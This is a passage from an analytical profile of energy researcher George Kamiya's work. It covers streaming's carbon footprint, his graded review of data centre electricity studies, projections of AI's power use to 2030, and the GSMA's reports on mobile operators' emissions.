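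This is a good reason for caution, but the original claim would hold only if the numbers were very wrong. If Netflix used three times the electricity it reported, Kamiya's total would rise by about 10%. If the true network figure were three times his, the total would rise by 46%. The German Environment Agency reached a similar conclusion in 2020. It commissioned a study, based partly on data recorded in data centres, and advised that people with fibre or fast copper broadband could stream at home without feeling guilty about the climate.

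Keilbach's stronger point is that Kamiya and the Carbon Trust counted only the electricity that equipment uses and left out the emissions from making it. Kamiya wrote that production causes about a third of a television's lifetime emissions, while a study for European broadcasters that Keilbach cites put it at 80%. Manufacturing would add about 13 grams to the 26 grams per hour Kamiya estimated for devices if the lower share is right, and about 100 grams if the higher one is. It could thus add more emissions than his entire estimate, though the total would still be far below 3.2 kg.

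### Measurements in the home

Malmodin (2023), in *Just measure IT!*, later metered the electronics in one Swedish household in late 2022. Ericsson's brief *Just measure IT* (January 2026) summarises the results. The modem and router drew an almost constant 12.7 watts, and ordinary use, including streaming, added 0.1 to 0.2 watts. Downloading a game by cable at more than 180 GB an hour added 0.3 watts.

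The measurements support Kamiya's switch to energy per hour and his emphasis on screens, though they cover only one household and could not include the network outside it. The family's 55-inch television averaged 140 watts and a newer 48-inch one averaged 65, so watching the smaller set instead of the larger one for an hour saves about as much electricity as he estimated for the whole streaming chain.

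Other researchers still use energy per gigabyte, as *Assessing the Carbon Footprint of Virtual Meetings* (2026) does for video calls. Some have also misread Kamiya. *E2E-StreamCarbon* (June 2026), by Otero Paños, Kartali and colleagues, measured the electricity a laptop's processor uses to encode and play video, but calculated network emissions at 36 grams per GB, citing him. His 36 grams is for an hour of viewing and includes the data centre and the screen. His figures put network emissions at about 4 grams per GB, so the paper's finding that networks cause most of streaming's emissions depends on a number about eight times too high. The paper also left out the display, which he had found to be the largest part of streaming's footprint.

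## What has he done since leaving the agency?

Kamiya joined the GSMA in 2023, where he studies mobile operators' energy use and emissions. As an independent consultant, he has also continued to estimate how much electricity data centres use, work he led at the IEA.

He started at the GSMA as Senior Manager of Climate Action, and a speaker biography on an OECD website still listed that title for the UN climate conference of November 2024. By July 2025 he was Climate Insights Director, according to *Mobile Net Zero 2025* (Kamiya, 2025). His biography for MWC Barcelona, the mobile industry's annual congress, also lists him as a Visiting Fellow at Reuben College, Oxford, but does not date the fellowship.

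According to Reuben College, he was also an associate editor for a special issue of the *Journal of Industrial Ecology* on the digital economy, and gave guest lectures on AI's environmental impact at Mila (an AI institute in Montreal), McGill University and TU Berlin. The IEA's April 2026 report on energy and AI, which he reviewed, lists him as an "independent consultant", with no mention of the GSMA.

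### Work for the Commission and the UN

In February 2024 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Energy Consumption in Data Centres and Broadband Communication Networks in the EU*, which Kamiya wrote with Paolo Bertoldi. They estimated that in 2022 data centres used 45–65 TWh, or 1.8–2.6% of the EU's electricity, and telecommunication networks used 25–30 TWh, or 1–1.2%. There were no official totals, so for data centres they combined 15 national estimates and filled the gaps with other indicators. Networks' share of electricity varied less between countries than data centres' share, probably because every country needs networks, while companies cluster data centres in a few places such as Ireland.

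Reuben College also says he co-wrote reports for UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), but does not name them. One is probably the *Digital Economy Report 2024*, because he later extended an analysis from it in his review of data centre studies.

### Grading a hundred studies

Kamiya's most thorough work since leaving the IEA is *Data Centre Energy Use* (2025), a review he wrote with Vlad Coroamă of the Roegen Centre for Sustainability in Switzerland, who contributed equally. It covers over 100 studies, reports and sets of statistics published since 2014.

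The client was EDNA, a research platform on networked devices within 4E, a programme in which 14 countries and the European Commission pool research on efficient equipment. The IEA's name is on the title page because 4E operates under its auspices, but 4E is legally autonomous. The review's conclusions are its two authors' own, and it is not a report by the IEA Secretariat, the staff Kamiya once belonged to.

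They wanted to explain why published figures disagreed so badly. Estimates and projections for 2020 ran from under 200 TWh to 1,200, and projections for 2030 from just over 200 to nearly 8,000. Kamiya and Coroamă first sorted the studies by method:

- Bottom-up models, such as the IEA's from 2017, start from counts of equipment.
- "Aggregated totals" add up the electricity use that companies or governments report.
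- "Temporal proxy extrapolation" takes an existing total and projects it forward, using a stand-in for demand, such as internet traffic, and an assumed rate of efficiency improvement.
- Hybrids mix these methods, and a few studies used something else, such as simulations of the whole economy.

Each author then graded the studies on a six-point scale, from low to very high, for their method, data and assumptions, and they settled differences by discussion. They had planned to use fixed scoring rules but dropped them because the studies varied too much. They did not grade studies that disclosed too little about their methods, including several by consultancies and banks.

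For 2023, the studies graded low gave estimates from 480 to 2,000 TWh, and all of them used extrapolation. Those graded higher gave estimates from 190 to 560 TWh. Kamiya and Coroamă concluded that method was the best guide to quality, which is partly circular because they graded the studies partly on method. The electricity use that companies report is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the grades, and it points to a total less than half the extrapolations' average of 790 TWh.

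They also graded some of their own work. Their "high" grades went to the IEA's 2017 report, the IEA tracking pages that Kamiya had worked on, and his study for the Commission. But they gave the IEA's 2024 electricity report a "medium", and pointed out that the IEA had probably mistaken an estimate of one year's growth in AI's electricity use for the total.

### Three routes to a total

Kamiya and Coroamă estimated data centres' electricity use in 2023 in three ways, leaving out cryptocurrency each time.

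| Route | Range (TWh) | Central estimate (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Global studies graded high | 210–440 | 335 |
| Sum of regional and national estimates | 290–470 | 360 |
| Data from 60 large operators, scaled up | 300–380 | 340 |

In the regional sum, the United States accounted for about 40% of data centre electricity use, China 25% and Europe 20%. Data centres used 21% of Ireland's electricity and 9% of Singapore's, but only about 1% of China's.

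For the third route, Kamiya and Coroamă collected figures from 60 companies, which together used 320 TWh, about 200 of it in data centres. They assumed that these companies made up 70–90% of the market for hyperscale centres and for colocation centres, where firms rent space for their own servers. That gives 220–285 TWh for the whole market. They added 71 TWh for companies' in-house data centres and 10–20 TWh for everything else, for a total of 300–380 TWh.

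They gave this same range as their final answer. It looks too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty, because the assumed market share alone changes the total by 65 TWh. The three routes also overlap. The regional sum draws on some of the same studies as the global review, and the 71 TWh comes from a 2020 paper that is one of the highly graded global studies. Four of those global sources are based on the same Lawrence Berkeley model, which Kamiya had helped extend in 2017, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

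Even so, the estimate of 340 TWh has held up. The IEA's later figures imply about 415 TWh in 2024, which is plausible after a year of fast growth.

### AI and the total for 2030

Most of the studies in the review put AI's electricity use in 2023 at 10–50 TWh. The main outlier was the research firm Gartner's estimate of 195 TWh. Kamiya and Coroamă settled on 30–50 TWh, or 10–15% of the electricity data centres used, and projected 200–400 TWh for 2030.

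Kamiya and Coroamă tested the highest projections by estimating the cost of the chips. Using 100 TWh in a year means an average load of 11.4 gigawatts, equal to 11.4 million Nvidia B200 chips at 1,000 watts each. At $30,000 apiece, those chips cost about $340 billion. An American plan to invest $500 billion in AI over five years would buy enough chips to use at most 146 TWh a year. If the whole world spent twice that sum, the chips would use at most about 300 TWh a year. Some studies projected 700–900 TWh, which would require over $2 trillion in chips. Kamiya and Coroamă thought this unrealistic.

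The test is less strict than it looks. They overstated consumption by assuming that every chip runs at full power all year, but understated it by leaving out cooling and the rest of the server. Expected spending has also grown. GSMA's *Energy Implications of AI for Mobile Operators* (2026), written with the consultancy EY, cites an estimate that data centres will need nearly $7 trillion in investment by 2030. Only part of that will go on chips, but spending $2 trillion on them no longer seems implausible.

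Kamiya and Coroamă expected AI to use 200–400 TWh of electricity in 2030, or 35–50% of data centres' total, which implies a total of about 570–800 TWh. They got nearly the same range, 600–800 TWh, by extending the 8–13% annual growth they had found since 2018.

The IEA now projects about 950 TWh, a fifth above the top of the implied range and two-thirds above the bottom. Consumption would have to grow by only 3 to 10% a year from the IEA's 2025 figure to end up within that range. The IEA's projection falls between the range and the review's faster case, in which AI raises growth to 20% a year and the total reaches 1,100–1,400 TWh.

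### Failed forecasts, and advice to journalists

Kamiya and Coroamă were cautious about high projections because earlier ones had been wrong. In 1999 a *Forbes* article titled "Dig more coal -- the PCs are coming" predicted that the internet economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade. In 2008 data centres used almost 2% of the country's electricity.

In 2015 Andrae and Edler, whom the review lists under Huawei, estimated data centres' future energy use by multiplying forecast traffic by the energy used per unit of traffic. They projected about 3,000 TWh for 2030 in their expected case and nearly 8,000 TWh in their worst case. Traffic is a poor guide to how much computing servers do, but the paper has almost 1,500 citations, and a news feature in *Nature* spread its numbers further. The Shift Project adapted the same model for the work behind its streaming figure. By 2020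 Andrae had cut the expected case to 974 TWh, but the old numbers continued to circulate.

Kamiya and Coroamă concluded that better studies had usually given lower figures and later proved right. But they thought the AI boom might differ from the two earlier false alarms, because the four largest operators' electricity use had already more than tripled between 2018 and 2023.

Andrae's revised figure doesn't fit that lesson well. They graded the 2020 paper "low-medium", yet its estimate of 974 TWh is within 3% of what the IEA now expects for 2030. The match is probably luck, since the paper still relied on data traffic, but several studies with better methods were much further off.

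Their advice to journalists is to avoid picking the most extreme scenario, whether it exaggerates the problem or plays it down. Journalists should also explain the uncertainties, separate local effects from global ones, and ask several experts about new research. For anyone outside the field, the review has four questions:

- Does the study rely mainly on measured data or bottom-up modelling?
- Does it state clearly what it covers?
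- Have the authors shown expertise in modelling data centres' energy use?
- If it looks more than five years ahead, does it have several scenarios, and do they rest on actual drivers of demand rather than a fixed growth rate?

If the answer to more than two of the questions is "no" or "I don't know", the study is probably weak. Peer review alone is not a reliable sign of quality, since Kamiya and Coroamă gave low or low-medium grades to five of the nine peer-reviewed global estimates. They also told modellers not to extend growth rates more than five years past their data, but their own figure of 600–800 TWh extends one for seven years, from 2023 to 2030.

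### Mobile operators' energy and emissions

Kamiya's main publication at the GSMA is an annual report on mobile operators' progress towards net zero emissions by 2050. *Mobile Net Zero 2026* (Kamiya, 2026) uses disclosures from 116 operators that together have 85% of the world's mobile connections. Adrien Berthelot contributed the work on AI and energy.

Operators used around 300 TWh in 2024, about 1% of the world's electricity and 16% more than in 2019. Most of the growth came from China. Electricity use per connection fell by 3% to 29 kWh a year, although mobile data traffic more than quadrupled.

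Energy use per gigabyte at 18 operators fell by 65% on average between 2019 and 2025, but the yearly improvement slowed from over 25% to 12%. Kamiya partly attributes the slowdown to slower growth in traffic. He stopped using per-gigabyte figures for streaming video because they fall whenever traffic rises, even if nobody improves the equipment. He now recommends also tracking energy per connection or by coverage.

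Retiring old equipment saves electricity. Consumption at 14 operators fell by 4.5% per year after they switched off their 3G networks, compared with 2% per year before.

Operators' own emissions, from their fuel and electricity, were about 115 million tonnes in 2024, or 0.2% of the world's greenhouse gases. They fell by 5% that year, to 13% below their 2019 level, and preliminary data suggest they fell a further 3% in 2025. On recent trends they will be 33% lower by 2030, short of the 45% that the industry's target requires.

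Those figures give operators credit for the renewable electricity they buy. Without that credit, the 2024 total is 137 million tonnes, based on the average emissions of local grids. The credit was much smaller in 2019, when renewables supplied only 10% of operators' electricity, compared with 24% in 2024. If each kWh of renewable power cut emissions by the same amount in both years, the grid-based total for 2019 was about 140 million tonnes, so it has hardly fallen since. The purchases may still help to get wind and solar farms built. But 18 operators that have pledged to use only renewable power got 45% of their renewable power through certificates sold separately from the electricity, which often do little to add new supply.

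About three-quarters of the industry's footprint comes from operators' suppliers and customers, and phones are part of this. Kamiya was lead author of *Rethinking Mobile Phones* (2025), a GSMA report on the business case for reusing and recycling them. The report covers manufacturing emissions, which he had left out of his streaming estimate. According to Kamiya, emissions from making an average smartphone fell 20% between 2019 and 2023, then rose 8% by 2025, probably because of larger storage and AI hardware.

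### What AI does to mobile networks

AI has had little effect on networks' electricity use so far. Kamiya and Berthelot report that traffic from generative AI apps nearly doubled in a year but was still only about 0.2% of mobile traffic in early 2026. In April 2026, the GSMA projected that such traffic would reach 5–20% by 2030. That looks high, since the share would be only about 3% by then even if it doubled every year.

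More traffic would not necessarily use much more electricity, for the same reason as with streaming. The larger risk is that operators build too much capacity because they expect an AI boom. Kamiya notes that the companies forecasting one include Cisco, Ericsson and Nokia, which sell network equipment. Recommendation algorithms that get people to watch more short videos could also add to demand. AI can save electricity too, for example by putting parts of the network to sleep when few people are using them. GSMA puts the savings in live networks at 5–15%.

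Data centres could change operators' consumption much more. Operators own less than 5% of the AI data centre capacity now running, but 12% of the capacity that companies have announced or are building, mostly in Asia. Once complete, these projects could add over 60 TWh, equal to a fifth of operators' current consumption.

### Working for the industry

Kamiya's employer represents companies with an interest in how large their energy use looks. In their review, he and Coroamă checked whether authors' affiliations predicted the quality of their studies and found little connection. The weakest studies before 2024 came from Huawei, McMaster University and The Shift Project. The best came from universities, a US national laboratory, the IEA and companies such as Ericsson and the operator Telia. Industry authors did not always give low figures; the 8,000 TWh projection, for example, came from Huawei.

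This is only partly reassuring. The finding is about data centres, while most of his GSMA work is about networks. It also depends on grades from two people, one of whom worked for the GSMA. Kamiya signed the review as "Independent Expert", and the title page does not mention his job. He did the review as a consultant, so the label is defensible. But Kamiya and Coroamă describe affiliation as useful context about possible bias, and by that standard he should have disclosed his job. He did not favour his employer in the grading. The estimate by GSMA Intelligence, the GSMA's research arm, went ungraded because it disclosed no method.

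His GSMA reports contain findings that were probably unwelcome to the association's members. According to the 2026 edition, the industry is not on track for its 2030 targets. GSMA's press release, *Access to Renewable Energy Critical to Keep Mobile Industry on Track* (2026), is more optimistic and calls for better access to clean energy so that the industry can "remain on track" for 2050.

One comparison in the report does make mobile networks look too good. Kamiya writes that an average mobile connection causes 11 kg of emissions a year, and a satellite broadband connection such as Starlink about 20 times as much, at 220 kg. At the world's average carbon intensity of electricity, 220 kg corresponds to a device drawing about 55 watts all year, roughly what the dish at a customer's home uses. The 11 kg, however, leaves out customers' equipment. Fixed broadband is a fairer comparison. By the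 report's figures, it uses about 50 kWh a year in the network and 80 kWh in the customer's home. That comes to nearly 60 kg, so the satellite connection emits about four times as much.
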